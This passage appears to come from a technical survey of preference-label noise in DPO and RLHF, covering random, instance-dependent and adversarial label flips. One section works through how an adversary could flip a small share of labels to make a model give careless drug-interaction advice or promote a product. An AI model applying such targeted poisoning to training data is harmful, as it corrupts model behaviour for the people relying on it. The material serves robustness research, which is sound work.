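| RW-DPO | 0.178 | 0.227 | 0.285 | 0.398 | 0.612 |

RW-DPO's main advantage over rDPO is on labels without flips, where its error is barely higher than plain DPO's. rDPO's error there is nearly three times that of plain DPO, and larger than the error DPO makes by ignoring a 10% flip rate. The candidate rates must not have included zero, because rDPO with e = 0 is DPO. The comparison therefore measures the error added by assuming flips that aren't there, and a developer could have avoided most of that error by allowing a rate of zero.

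At flip rates of 20% to 40%, RW-DPO leads the forward correction by half a point to two points. Some of that lead may come from tuning. Luo and colleagues chose every method's settings on a clean validation set one fifth the size of the data, but they chose from 18 combinations for RW-DPO and from only three to seven for each of the other methods. When they tuned only the cut, with six candidates, RW-DPO's errors at 20% and 30% were 0.298 and 0.417, slightly higher than the forward correction's.

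In these simulations, the best cut also depended on the flip rate. Among cuts fixed in advance at 1.25, 1 and 0.85, the best was 1.25 at a flip rate of 10%, 1 at 20%, and 0.85 at 30% and 40%. A cut of 0.85 at a flip rate of 10% gave an error of 0.409, worse than plain DPO. So RW-DPO needs no estimate of ε, but in these simulations it did need clean labels to choose the cut.

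## Do the guarantees survive when some pairs are flipped more often than others?

Flip rates probably vary within a dataset. An annotator comparing two long legal answers at the end of a shift is likely to make more mistakes than one comparing two short answers in the morning. Under this instance-dependent noise, each pair has its own flip rate ε, which can depend on the prompt, the answers or the annotator. If every rate is below one half, the labels still show which answer people prefer in each pair. But most of the other guarantees fail, and a policy can rank the wrong answer first even with unlimited labels.

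### What survives on each pair

The flip formula, q − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2), still holds for each pair with its own flip rate ε, so q and p lie on the same side of 1/2 whenever ε is below 1/2. With enough labels, a predictor that can treat each pair separately will pick the right winner for every pair without knowing any flip rate.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves this for classification and also bounds an imperfect predictor's regret, which is its error rate minus the lowest possible error rate. Choosing the worse answer of a pair adds |2p − 1| to the regret on clean labels but only (1 − 2ε)|2p − 1| to the regret on recorded labels. The clean regret is therefore at most the recorded regret divided by 1 − 2ε_max, where ε_max is the highest flip rate of any pair. If that rate is 40%, a recorded regret of one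 percentage point means a clean regret of at most five points.

When flip rates differ between pairs, only the comparison of p with one half survives. Menon and colleagues show that p exceeds another threshold t exactly when q exceeds t + ε(1 − 2t), where ε is the pair's flip rate. For example, a developer who wants to keep only pairs with p above 0.8 needs a cutoff of 0.68 on the recorded share q where ε is 20%, and 0.56 where it is 40%. DPO's margins depend on the exact value of p, so they can't be recovered without the flip rates.

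The result also requires errors to be equally likely in both directions on each pair. Suppose annotators who like long answers reverse 30% of the labels that favour the shorter answer and none of the others. If the shorter answer wins 60% of clean comparisons, it wins only 0.7 × 60% = 42% of recorded ones. The recorded labels therefore rank the two answers in the wrong order, as with slot-dependent errors, even though both flip rates (30% and 0%) are below one half.

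### Why one correction rate is biased

Suppose a developer uses robust DPO (rDPO) with an assumed rate e on a pair whose real rate is ε. If m is the margin in favour of the clean label, the average of the corrected loss over the possible flip is

ℓ(m) + (ε − e)m/(1 − 2e).

The second term is zero only if e equals ε, but it can average to zero over a dataset. If e is the correct average flip rate, the average of the second term over all pairs is the covariance between flip rate and margin, divided by 1 − 2e. rDPO is therefore unbiased for a policy whose margins are uncorrelated with the flip rates. If a policy has larger margins where flips are rarer, rDPO underestimates its loss.

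This favours policies that exaggerate the margins on the reliable pairs. Suppose half of the pairs have no flips, the other half have a 40% flip rate, and p is 0.9 for all of them. With e set to 0.2, the correct average flip rate, rDPO's target on the reliable pairs is 1.17, which no finite margin can reach, while plain DPO would match those pairs exactly. On the other pairs, rDPO's target is 0.63, which gives a margin of 0.55 instead of 2.20.

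### How the wrong answer can come first

The guarantee for separate pairs applies to predictors that can assign any margin to any pair. Menon and colleagues note that it may fail when the margins are restricted, as they always are in DPO. A policy implies one reward for each answer, and every margin is the difference between two of these rewards. Even a policy with a free parameter for every answer can't match arbitrary win rates on the three pairs formed from three answers.

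Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 0.2, 0 and −2, and people compare each pair equally often. In clean comparisons, A beats B 55% of the time and C 90% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. Now suppose 30% of labels flip at random, but only on the A–C pair. A's share of wins against C falls to 66%, still a clear majority.

When all pairs have the same number of labels, the rewards that minimize the DPO loss reproduce each answer's expected number of wins, and they rank the answers by that number. The table gives the expected wins when each pair is compared once.

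| Answer | No flips | 30% flips on A–C only | 30% flips on every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.45 | 1.21 | 1.18 |
| B | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

With flips on A–C only, B has the highest total and ranks first, although A wins most recorded comparisons with each of the others. B's fitted reward is 0.18 above A's, but its true reward is 0.2 below A's. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the policy produces B six times as often as A, when clean labels would have led it to produce A about seven times as often as B. Any flip rate above 15% on A–C puts B first, while a 30% flip rate on every pair affects more labels but leaves A first.

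No single correction rate solves the problem. rDPO with rate e changes a total W to (W − 2e)/(1 − 2e). This keeps the totals in the same order, so B comes first at every assumed rate for which the loss has a minimum. The forward correction also puts B first when e is the average flip rate of 10%. Either method would recover the true rewards if it used a rate of 30% for the A–C pair and zero for the others.

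The sigmoid loss, which needs no flip rate, eventually ranks this example correctly. It is lowest when every margin is infinite in the direction of the majority, and the majorities still give the order A, B, C. But early in training, when all margins are near zero, it pushes the three rewards apart in proportion to the win totals, so stopping early could leave B ahead.

### Errors on hard pairs do less harm

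B overtook A because the flips fell on the most lopsided pair. If they had fallen on the close pair, A–B, the totals would have been 1.42 for A and 1.36 for B, and A would have stayed first.

Menon and colleagues study a general version of this case, in which flips become rarer, or at least no more common, as clean preferences get stronger. They consider it a reasonable model of human annotators, who probably make more mistakes on harder examples. They prove that, under this condition, an example with a higher clean probability than another also has a higher recorded probability, even if the two have different flip rates.

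For preferences, this means that q rises with the reward gap. If people compare all pairs equally often, an answer with a higher reward has more expected wins, so plain DPO ranks all the answers correctly. If they compare only some pairs, the ranking can still be wrong, as in the earlier four-answer example with uniform flips.

Menon and colleagues also use an algorithm called Isotron, which needs neither the flip rates nor the logistic curve. It alternates between fitting the weights of a linear score and fitting any rising curve from that score to the recorded probability. They tested it on images of the handwritten digits 6 and 7, flipping labels more often for images that were harder to tell apart. With 16% of labels flipped, Isotron and ordinary regularized regression were both about 99% accurate. With 45% flipped, Isotron was 81% accurate and regression 69%. However, the fitted curve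 reflects both the uncertainty in the clean labels and the flips, so it can't give a preference policy the correct margins unless the clean curve is known.

### FA-DPO: predicting the flip rate

Another approach is to estimate each pair's flip rate from features of the pair. *When Human Preferences Flip*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, does this in a method called flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO). It models the flip rate as

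ε = σ(ω·h + ω₀),

where h is a list of six features of the pair and ω and ω₀ are trainable weights. The features are the average and the absolute difference of three quantities for the two answers: their lengths, their log-probabilities and their implied rewards. Swapping the answers leaves all six unchanged.

The loss is the forward correction with this ε in place of a constant. The gradient weight of a label is its DPO weight, σ(−m), multiplied by

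(1 − 2ε)σ(m) / [(1 − 2ε)σ(m) + ε].

At ε = 0.2, a label that agrees with the policy by a margin of 1 has weight 0.18, and one that disagrees by the same margin has weight 0.33. Both weights are about 30% of those under rDPO. At ε = 0.5 the weight is zero, and above that it is negative, so the label counts as evidence for the other answer. At ε = 0.8, a label that agrees with the policy by a margin of 1 has weight −0.33.

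Two theorems support the method. The first is that minimizing the FA-DPO loss on recorded labels gives the same policy as minimizing the DPO loss on clean ones, provided the FA-DPO loss uses the true flip rate of every pair and none of these rates is exactly one half. The proof relies on a result about unrestricted predictors, so applying the theorem to an actual policy also requires the policy class to include a policy that matches the true preference probabilities.

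The second theorem shows that if the policy already implies the true clean probabilities, gradient descent with a small enough step size shrinks the squared error in the flip model's weights by at least a constant factor at every step. The proof assumes that the features vary in every direction and that the weights start close to their true values. It also requires every p to stay at least a fixed distance from one half, because flips don't change the recorded probability of an evenly matched pair, and its labels therefore carry no information about ε.

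One theorem therefore shows that FA-DPO can find the right policy if it has the right flip rates, and the other shows that it can find the flip rates if it has the right policy. In practice it starts with neither, and the theorems don't show that alternating between the two estimates leads to the right answer.

Several combinations of language model and flip model may also fit the data equally well, because p and ε can be ambiguous across a whole group of pairs, not only on a single pair. If recorded preferences between long answers look weak, the language model can learn weak preferences there, or the flip model can learn a high flip rate. Replacing every p with 1 − p and every ε with 1 − ε also leaves all recorded probabilities unchanged, so a policy with every preference reversed fits the data equally well when combined with a flip model that treats most labels as wrong.

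### An experiment with reversible flips

To test FA-DPO, *When Human Preferences Flip* added artificial flips to UltraFeedback and to HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's dialogue data. For UltraFeedback, the paper first removed pairs with similar quality scores, which left 42,400 of 61,100 training pairs. It then used a logistic model of each pair's features to assign a flip probability, and reversed the label whenever that probability was at least 0.8. It tuned the model until the desired share of labels was flipped.

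The table gives the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model on test pairs without added flips. In the runs with no flips, training used all of UltraFeedback.

| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback: DPO | rDPO | FA-DPO | HH_Golden: DPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% | 98.9% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
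| 30% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 71.0% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% | 58.6% | 56.8% | 98.8% |

At 40% flips on UltraFeedback, FA-DPO leads rDPO by 23 points, far more than sampling error could explain. But the threshold makes the flips deterministic, so each pair has a flip rate of either 0 or 1, and no method that assumes rates below one half has a guarantee here. Collecting more labels for a flipped pair wouldn't help, because they would all be wrong too.

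A model can also learn the flipping rule from consistent flips and apply it to new pairs. For example, if labels on long answers are reversed, a model can learn to prefer the worse of two long answers. A model that learned both the preferences and the flipping rule perfectly would be right on exactly the test pairs that the rule doesn't flip, so its accuracy would be about 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% at flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. DPO's accuracy on HH_Golden is within four percentage points of these figures at every flip rate, so it seems to have learned the recorded labels well, including the flips.

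FA-DPO has a large advantage in this test because its flip model has the same logistic form as the model that generated the flips. The experimenters limited it to the two length features in these runs to imitate an imperfect estimate, but accuracy hardly fell, so length probably accounted for most of the flips.

Under the (1 − 2ε)² rule, random flips at 40% would have made 42,400 labels only as informative as about 1,700 clean ones. A deterministic flip destroys no information if the learner can work out which pairs are flipped, which is probably why FA-DPO does about as well at 40% flips as at 20%. The experiment therefore shows that FA-DPO can detect and undo a systematic reversal tied to a measured feature, but it doesn't measure how well FA-DPO handles random errors whose rates vary between, say, 10% and 40%.

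The result also depended on how training began. The standard procedure first trains the policy briefly on the recorded labels, then fits the flip model, and then alternates between the two. On HH_Golden with 20% flips, accuracy was between 97% and 99% with this warm-up and between 77% and 85% without it. The lower range is close to the 80% expected from a model that has learned the flipping rule as a preference. This suggests that both explanations fit the labels and that the starting point influences which one training leads to.

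FA-DPO's advantage was smaller in written answers on UltraFeedback. With 40% flips, it beat the starting model in 69.8% of comparisons, compared with 67.3% for ROPO, 64.4% for DPO and 57.8% for rDPO. With no added flips, DPO and FA-DPO both scored about 67%. FA-DPO's lead was clearer on HH_Golden with 40% flips, where it scored 78.6% and rDPO scored 54.1%.

### Using a few clean labels

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that flip rates for individual examples generally can't be identified from noisy labels alone, and uses a small set of clean labels to estimate flip rates.

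CleanRM trains a reward model on single answers that users have marked good or bad. Each answer x has two flip rates: μ(x), the chance that a good answer is marked bad, and ν(x), the chance that a bad one is marked good. A small network on top of a language model predicts both. CleanRM then corrects each recorded label r to (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν). This is the same formula as for noisy rewards in GRPO, except that the rates depend on the answer.

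CleanRM trains the flip-rate network by comparing the noisy examples with the clean set using optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one collection of points into another with the smallest total distance moved. The distance between two examples is larger when their answers differ in content or their labels disagree. Training adjusts the network's estimated flip rates to reduce the total distance, so that corrected labels come to resemble clean labels on similar answers. The reward model is then trained on the unbiased loss with these rates.

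Pan and colleagues prove that the loss is unbiased if the flip rates are correct, and that the estimated rates converge to the true ones if the corrected labels come to match the clean ones. The second result requires every small neighbourhood of answers to contain both good and bad ones. Its proof also uses corrected labels averaged over the possible flips of a known clean label, which can't be computed during training. When μ = ν = 0.2, a single corrected label is either 1.33 or −0.33, so a set of them can't exactly match clean labels of zero and one. The evidence for the practical method is therefore mainly experimental.

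In the experiments, 5% of the training labels stayed clean, and the rest flipped at rates that depended on another reward model's scores. Pan and colleagues measured performance with R², where 1 means perfect prediction of the clean labels and 0 means no better than predicting their average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
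| Unbiased loss, one flip rate | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Forward correction, varying rates | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Varying rates improve on a single rate in all three datasets, but the single-rate version assumes that both kinds of error are equally common, so some of the improvement may come from allowing a separate rate for each kind. The unbiased loss also beats the forward correction here, contrary to the earlier results in image classification. The main comparison doesn't include a reward model trained only on the clean 5% (roughly 1,800 labels for HelpSteer), so it is hard to judge how much the noisy labels added.

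Pan and colleagues leave pairs of answers to future work. A simpler option is to group pairs that are likely to share a flip rate, such as those with short answers and those with long ones, and relabel a sample from each group. By the earlier calculation, a standard error of two percentage points requires about 1,100 pairs per group with two careful labels each, so ten groups would need 22,000 careful labels.

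### Learning the weights instead

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, correct the labels with weights and never estimate a flip rate. If a label for y₁ has weight g₁ and a label for y₂ on the same pair has weight g₂, the best margin under weighted DPO is

logit(q) + log(g₁/g₂).

The right ratio of weights therefore restores the clean margin under any pattern of flips. For p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, labels favoring the better answer should count 3.2 times as much as labels favoring the worse one.

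The method chooses the weights by solving two nested optimization problems. The inner one trains a policy on the weighted noisy labels, and the outer one adjusts the weights so that this policy does well on clean labels. Qu and colleagues prove that the best weights recover the clean margin on every pair. The theorem allows a separate weight for each label on each pair and assumes that the clean preference probabilities are available for the outer problem. Anyone with that much clean data could train on it directly, so the theorem is mainly a check that the objective is sound.

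The practical version uses no clean labels. A small network sets each label's weight from the sum and difference of the two implied rewards. For the outer problem, software translates the prompt into Chinese and back, and the policy should prefer the same answer as with the original wording. The outer problem uses only pairs on which the policy is at least 60% confident.

This consistency test can't detect a systematic error. A policy that has learned to prefer the worse of two long answers can keep that preference when the prompt is reworded. The test may still help against random flips, since a memorized mistake is more likely to depend on the exact wording.

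Qu and colleagues tested only uniform random flips, so their results don't show whether the method handles varying rates. In summarization with 20% flips, the method gave unflipped labels an average weight of 0.72 and flipped ones 0.33. In dialogue with 40% flips, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.50. A version that used clean labels for the outer problem did about as well overall, with win rates against DPO of 39% to 73%, compared with 41% to 74% without them.

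### When the annotator determines the flip rate

Many datasets record who gave each label, which helps if some annotators are more careful than others. If developers assign pairs to annotators at random, every pair has the same average flip rate, and the theory for uniform flips applies. *RE-PO* uses this argument to treat datasets without annotator names as the work of one annotator. The argument fails if, for example, less careful annotators receive most of the programming questions.

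Even when pairs are assigned to annotators at random, ignoring who labeled each pair wastes information. Suppose half of the labels come from annotators who never make a mistake and half from annotators with a 40% flip rate. If all the labels are pooled and treated as having a 20% flip rate, each label on a close pair is worth 0.36 clean labels. Using each group's own flip rate raises the average to (1 + 0.04)/2 = 0.52, which is equivalent to collecting 44% more labels.

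RE-PO estimates a reliability η for each annotator, which is one minus that person's flip rate. Given the current policy, the probability that a label is correct is

w = ησ(m) / [ησ(m) + (1 − η)σ(−m)].

At η = 0.8, the weight w is 0.92 for a label that agrees with the policy by a margin of 1, 0.60 for one that disagrees by 1, and 0.17 for one that disagrees by 3. The policy trains with weight w on the recorded label and 1 − w on its reverse, so the push on a margin m is w − σ(m), which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. The annotator's new reliability is the average of w over their labels. RE-PO and FA-DPO have the same weights because both use the forward correction, but in RE-PO the flip rate depends on the annotator instead of the pair.

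RE-PO's convergence proof assumes that the true preference probabilities are known. It holds for any starting reliability strictly between 0 and 1, unless all those probabilities are one half. If the probabilities are unknown, knowing who gave each label lets us estimate only the annotators' relative reliability. Suppose that, over many labels of similar pairs, one annotator prefers y₁ 82% of the time and another 66%. Their flip rates could be 10% and 30% if the true probability of preferring y₁ is p = 0.9, or 0% and 25% if p = 0.82. In both cases the first annotator is twice as informative as the second, measured by 1 − 2ε, but finding the actual flip rates requires other information.

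On MultiPref, where each of the 227 annotators is identified, RE-PO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model. On UltraFeedback data, where RE-PO used a single shared reliability, the gains were 3.3 and 7.0 points. The gains on MultiPref may not come from knowing the annotators. Running RE-PO on MultiPref with one shared reliability would have tested this.

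Knowing who labeled each pair can also reveal lasting disagreement between annotators. But RE-PO would assign an annotator whose tastes are opposite to the majority's a reliability below one half, and count their labels as evidence for the majority's preferences. Whether this corrects the labels depends on whose preferences the model is supposed to follow.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) studies such reversals in reinforcement learning for simulated robots. Each expert has a trust value α and prefers the first of two behaviours with probability σ(αΔ), where Δ is the reward gap. A negative α reverses the expert's labels, and an α near zero gives them almost no weight. Under this model, an expert with low positive trust still makes few mistakes when the gap is very large, whereas the flip model has the same error rate at every gap.

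They prove that unlimited labels determine the rewards and trust values up to a change of scale, a constant added to all rewards, and a change of sign. This requires that the comparisons link all the behaviours together and that the experts be linked through shared comparisons with unequal rewards. Fixing the largest trust value at 1 in absolute size removes the ambiguity in scale. The sign remains ambiguous because reversing every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the labels can't determine whether most experts are right or most are wrong.

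In practice, the starting point determines the sign. If all rewards start equal and all experts start with the same trust, the first update works like a majority vote. In simulations from this start, all 200 runs reached the correct sign when three experts were reliable and one reversed the true preferences, but none did when one was reliable and three reversed them. When rewards started at large random values, 36% of runs reached the correct sign with the reliable majority and 62.5% with the unreliable majority.

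Hosseini and colleagues repeated the test with ten experts, using every mixture of reliable, random and reversed ones. The equal start succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones, and random experts made little difference. The experts in these simulations labelled separate sets of behaviours, so the method can work even when the theorem's condition on shared comparisons fails.

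DPO also starts with all margins at zero, so its first updates follow the majority of labels. RE-PO adds the assumption that most labels are right by setting every annotator's starting reliability to 0.9.

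## What changes when an adversary chooses which labels to flip?

Someone who wants a model to recommend their product, or to give bad advice on one subject, could flip preference labels on purpose. They would choose the labels whose reversal does the most damage, whereas random errors affect every subject alike. Zhou and colleagues model this with the strong corruption model from robust statistics. An adversary inspects the whole dataset, including the clean labels, and can then change up to a fraction α of the labels to any value, where α is below one half.

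Robust DPO (rDPO) works because random flips have a predictable average effect, which the loss can subtract. An adversary's flips have no such average.

### A few labels in one place

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, and in 200 of them (2%) people choose between a careful and a careless answer about drug interactions. They prefer the careful answer 90% of the time. The table shows the margin that DPO reaches on this subject if the policy can treat it separately from other subjects.

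| What happens to the labels | Share of all labels changed | Wins for the careful answer, out of 200 | DPO margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 180 | 2.20 |
| Random flips at a 2% rate | 2% | about 177 | 2.03 |
| Adversary flips 80 labels | 0.8% | 100 | 0 |
| Adversary flips 160 labels | 1.6% | 20 | −2.20 |

If people preferred the careful answer every time, the adversary would need to flip 1% of all labels to produce a tie and 2% to reverse the preference completely. Flipping 2% of labels at random barely matters, because only about four of those flips affect labels on this subject.

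More data doesn't help. Out of a million comparisons, 20,000 would concern drug interactions, and an adversary able to flip 0.8% of all labels could flip 8,000 of those. The score would again be level, with less sampling error than before.

A better loss doesn't help either. If people really preferred the careless answer 90% of the time, a different adversary could flip 80 labels and produce the same 100–100 split. The data would be the same in both cases, so whichever answer the learner favoured would be wrong in one of them.

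The suboptimality gap can stay small despite this kind of damage because it averages over all prompts. If 2% of prompts are about drug interactions and the policy always gives the careless answer to them, the average reward falls by at most 0.02 × 2.2 = 0.044.

### The error that doesn't shrink

Zhou and colleagues bound the error of rDPO's weights for log-linear policies. They allow for both kinds of damage at once, an adversary who sets a fraction α of the clean labels and random flips that follow at a known rate ε. The stronger result assumes uniform coverage, meaning that the feature differences between paired answers vary in every direction, with a mean square of at least ξ. With high probability, the error is then at most a constant times

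α/(γξ) + 1/(γξ(1 − 2ε)√n),

where γ is again the smallest slope of σ over the allowed margins. The second term is the usual sampling error from n labels. The first term is the adversary's contribution, and it stays the same however large n becomes.

The first term arises because the recorded label z (1 if it favours y₁, 0 otherwise) appears in the DPO loss only in the term −zm. Flipping z therefore changes the pair's gradient by its feature difference, whatever the current policy is. If every feature difference has length at most 1, flipping a fraction α of the labels moves the average gradient by at most α. Dividing by the curvature of the loss, which is at least γξ, bounds the resulting error in the weights.

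Without uniform coverage, Zhou and colleagues bound the root mean square error in the margins of the training pairs instead. The bound is a constant times

√α/γ + √(d/n)/(γ(1 − 2ε)),

where d is the number of features. The drug example shows where the square root comes from. Reversing the preference changes the margin by 4.4 on 2% of the pairs and leaves the others alone, so the root mean square error is 4.4 × √0.02 = 0.62. An adversary who gives up all influence elsewhere can cause a large error on a fraction α of the pairs, and averaging the squares turns that fraction into √α.

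As with random flips, multiplying the second expression by the coverage factor √κ and by a limit on the length of the weights gives a bound on DPO's suboptimality gap. Zhou and colleagues were the first to prove such a bound for a DPO-style method when an adversary chooses the flips.

This robustness comes from the limited influence of a single label on the logistic loss, not from rDPO's correction. The bounds still hold when rDPO's assumed flip rate, e, is zero, which makes it plain DPO. Setting e above zero to guard against an adversary makes things worse, because the correction multiplies the effect of every changed label by 1/(1 − 2e), which is 1.67 when e = 0.2.

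### Before or after the random flips

The same factor appears when labels do contain random flips and the adversary acts after them. Suppose 20% of the labels in the drug example are first flipped at random. The careful answer's score falls from 180 to about 148 out of 200, so the adversary has to change only 48 labels to bring it down to 100, an even split. An adversary who acted before the random flips would have to change 80, because random flips keep an even split even. The ratio of 80 to 48 is 1.67, or 1/(1 − 2ε).

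An adversary who acts last and changes z from 1 to 0 moves rDPO's corrected label from 1.33 to −0.33. If the adversary acts first, the changed label is then subject to random flips like any other, so the average of the corrected label moves only from 1 to 0. Zhou and colleagues therefore multiply the adversary's term in both bounds by 1/(1 − 2ε) when the adversary acts last. The sampling term is the same in either order, and the method can be used without knowing the order.

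This matters when randomized response protects annotators' privacy, because a malicious user can skip the randomizer and send a chosen label, which amounts to acting after the flips. At a privacy parameter of 0.5, where 38% of labels flip, that label has about four times the effect it would have had if randomized.

Zhou and colleagues think the factor 1/(1 − 2ε) is unavoidable with uniform coverage. They suspect that without uniform coverage, a better analysis would reduce the factor to its square root. The count of labels above also suggests a square root, because an adversary who acts last can in effect change 1/(1 − 2ε) times as many labels, and the bound depends on the square root of the number changed.

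They also tested both orders by training GPT2-large, a small language model, on 1,697 synthetic comparisons of low-risk and high-risk financial choices. With 10% of labels corrupted and a privacy parameter of 1, rDPO's win rate against the starting model was 69.6% when corruption came before the privacy flips and 65.4% when it came after. At a privacy parameter of 0.5, the win rates were 64.4% and 58.6%. However, they chose the corrupted labels at random, so the experiment compares slightly different rates of random flipping and doesn't test an adversary. By my calculation from their procedure, corruption before the flips leaves about 32% of labels wrong at a parameter of 1, and corruption after them leaves 34%. At 0.5, the shares are 40% and 44%.

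### Trimming the labels that fit worst

A defender could try to remove the adversary's labels. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete theory of this approach. It is a July 2026 revision of work first posted in 2024 and presented at the AISTATS conference (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2025). In its setting, the adversary can change both the answers and the labels in a fraction α of the comparisons. The learner trains a reward model and then a policy, which may take H steps. A language model that gives a single answer corresponds to H = 1.

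In the first stage, trimmed maximum likelihood, the learner looks for the reward weights and the fraction 1 − α of comparisons that together give the highest likelihood. It starts with all weights at zero, then alternates between keeping the comparisons that the current weights make most likely and refitting the weights to them. It stops when the likelihood improves by less than α². ROPO's filter alternates in the same way. Before fitting, the learner rescales the features and filters out unusual ones to guard against altered answers.

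With uniform coverage, the learner can use these weights directly. Otherwise, it builds a confidence set of all weights whose likelihood on the data is close to that of the trimmed estimate. It then chooses pessimistically, picking the policy with the highest worst-case reward over the set. The learner measures each policy's reward relative to a reference policy, because the comparisons contain information only about differences in reward.

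The table shows how the bound on the gap grows with α under three assumptions about coverage. It omits the factors for d, H and the coverage itself.

| Coverage assumption | Growth with α | α = 1% | α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | α · exp(√log(1/α)) | 0.086 | 0.014 |
| Finite relative condition number | α^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| The same, plus a bounded generalized coverage ratio | √α | 0.10 | 0.032 |

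The relative condition number is finite if the data vary in every direction that matters for the target policy. The generalized coverage ratio instead limits how far that policy's average features may lie in directions that are rare in the data. It improves the bound because it lets Mandal and colleagues build a robust learner that returns the slope of the best achievable reward with respect to the weights. In the middle row, the method has to estimate this slope from small differences between corrupted reward estimates, which magnifies their errors.

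At α = 1%, the uniform-coverage rate is barely better than √α, although Mandal and colleagues summarize it as nearly proportional to α. The rate becomes clearly better than √α only when α is much smaller. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies the same kind of adversary when several agents learn together and each comparison has a separate label for every agent.

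Trimming does little against concentrated flips. After the adversary flips 160 labels in the drug example, 180 of the 200 labels favour the careless answer. A model that fits them will assign low probability to the other 20, so trimming is most likely to drop the labels that still favour the careful answer. When only labels are corrupted, trimming may not be worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues get an error proportional to α/ξ from ordinary maximum likelihood, while the earlier analysis of trimming that they cite gave α log(1/α). They also get √α under a relative condition number, compared with α^(1/4) here, though their adversary can't change the answers.

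### A wrong inequality and its repair

Zhou and colleagues found an error in the proof for uniform coverage in the 2024 version. Showing that the trimmed estimate is close to the true weights requires a lower limit on the curvature of the loss. That limit should use γ, but the proof used 1/4, the largest slope of σ, because it applied an inequality in the wrong direction to a negative quantity. As a result, the proof's bound lacked the exponential factor 1/γ.

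The July 2026 revision corrects this step. The theorem for uniform coverage now contains a factor of e^(2L), where L bounds the size of the features, and this factor plays the role of 1/γ. The summary table at the start of the paper still omits the factor.

Two problems remain in the revised proof. The factor e^(2L) holds only for reward gaps of about L or less, but the algorithm searches over weights with norm up to √(Hd), which allow gaps of up to L√(Hd). With H = 1, L = 1 and 100 features, the factor could be e¹⁰, about 22,000, instead of e², about 7. Restricting the search to weights that imply small reward gaps would probably fix this. The proof also ends with a term in α/ξ², whereas the theorem states α/ξ. The difference is large when there are many features, because ξ is then small. The revision answers the published criticism, but I wouldn't rely on the constants or the exact dependence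 on coverage.

### A limit for every method

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves a lower bound for the related problem of learning from recorded rewards. Suppose the data cover d different choices. At least one choice has no more than 1/d of the records, and an adversary who changes only records for that choice can shift the choice's average reward by dα. If another choice has an average reward halfway between the true and shifted values, the learner can't tell which of the two choices is better. Whichever it picks, it loses about dα/2 in one of the two possible cases.

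Every method therefore has a gap of order dα on some problem, or dHα when the policy takes H steps. This holds even if the adversary changes only rewards and the learner decides how often to sample each choice. Robustness is impossible in the worst case once d reaches 1/α, which is 100 choices when α = 1%.

The same argument applies to preferences. Suppose a prompt has d possible answers. Each comparison involves two of them, so some answer appears in at most 2/d of the comparisons, and the adversary can move its win rate by dα/2. When answers are closely matched, this changes the answer's apparent reward by about 2dα. An answer that appears better than the rest by dα may actually be worse by dα. The policy might give the misjudged answer every time, so the damage isn't confined to a rare subject as it was in the drug example. Zhou and colleagues reach the same conclusion by arguing that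 learning from comparisons is at least as hard as learning from rewards.

With uniform coverage, the lower bound nearly matches what rDPO achieves. If no feature difference is longer than 1, ξ is at most 1/d. When ξ equals 1/d, rDPO's error from corruption is proportional to dα/γ, which differs from the lower bound only by the factor 1/γ. Under weaker coverage, the best upper bound grows as √α and the lower bound as α, and nobody has shown which is closer to the best achievable error.

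### When the corrupted fraction is unknown

Mandal and colleagues need to know α, the fraction of the data an adversary has changed, to decide how many comparisons to trim. Zhang and colleagues prove that, without uniform coverage, a learner that doesn't know whether an attack took place cannot both learn the best policy from clean data and remain reliable when a fraction α of the data has been changed. This holds even if the learner knows how many records the adversary *could* change.

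Their example uses two choices with yes-or-no rewards, but it translates directly to preferences. Suppose the reference policy almost always gives answer B, and comparisons between A and B make up 1% of the data. A wins 90% of them. People may really prefer A, or they may prefer B 90% of the time and an adversary has flipped 0.8% of all labels. If a method learns from clean data, it must eventually switch to A after seeing these comparisons, so an adversary can make it choose the worse answer. If it instead ignores comparisons this scarce, it will stay with B even when A is better by a reward of 2.2.

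Zhang and colleagues point out that a learner able to collect more data could avoid this problem by trying both choices equally often, so that the adversary no longer controls most of the evidence about A. For preferences, this means collecting new comparisons of A and B from people the adversary can't influence. Uniform coverage also removes the need to know α, but the guarantee is informative only if α is smaller than ξ.

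### Sparse corruption

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) study an intermediate case in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*. On up to s pairs, the adversary shifts the log-odds of the label by any amount up to a fixed limit, and the annotator then chooses at random with the new odds. Unlike random flips, this adversary can concentrate on one subject, but it can't see the clean labels or guarantee how any pair will be labeled.

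Their method, R³M, estimates a shift δ for each label along with the rewards, and adds a penalty of λ|δ| to the loss. For a label with margin m, the best shift is

δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0).

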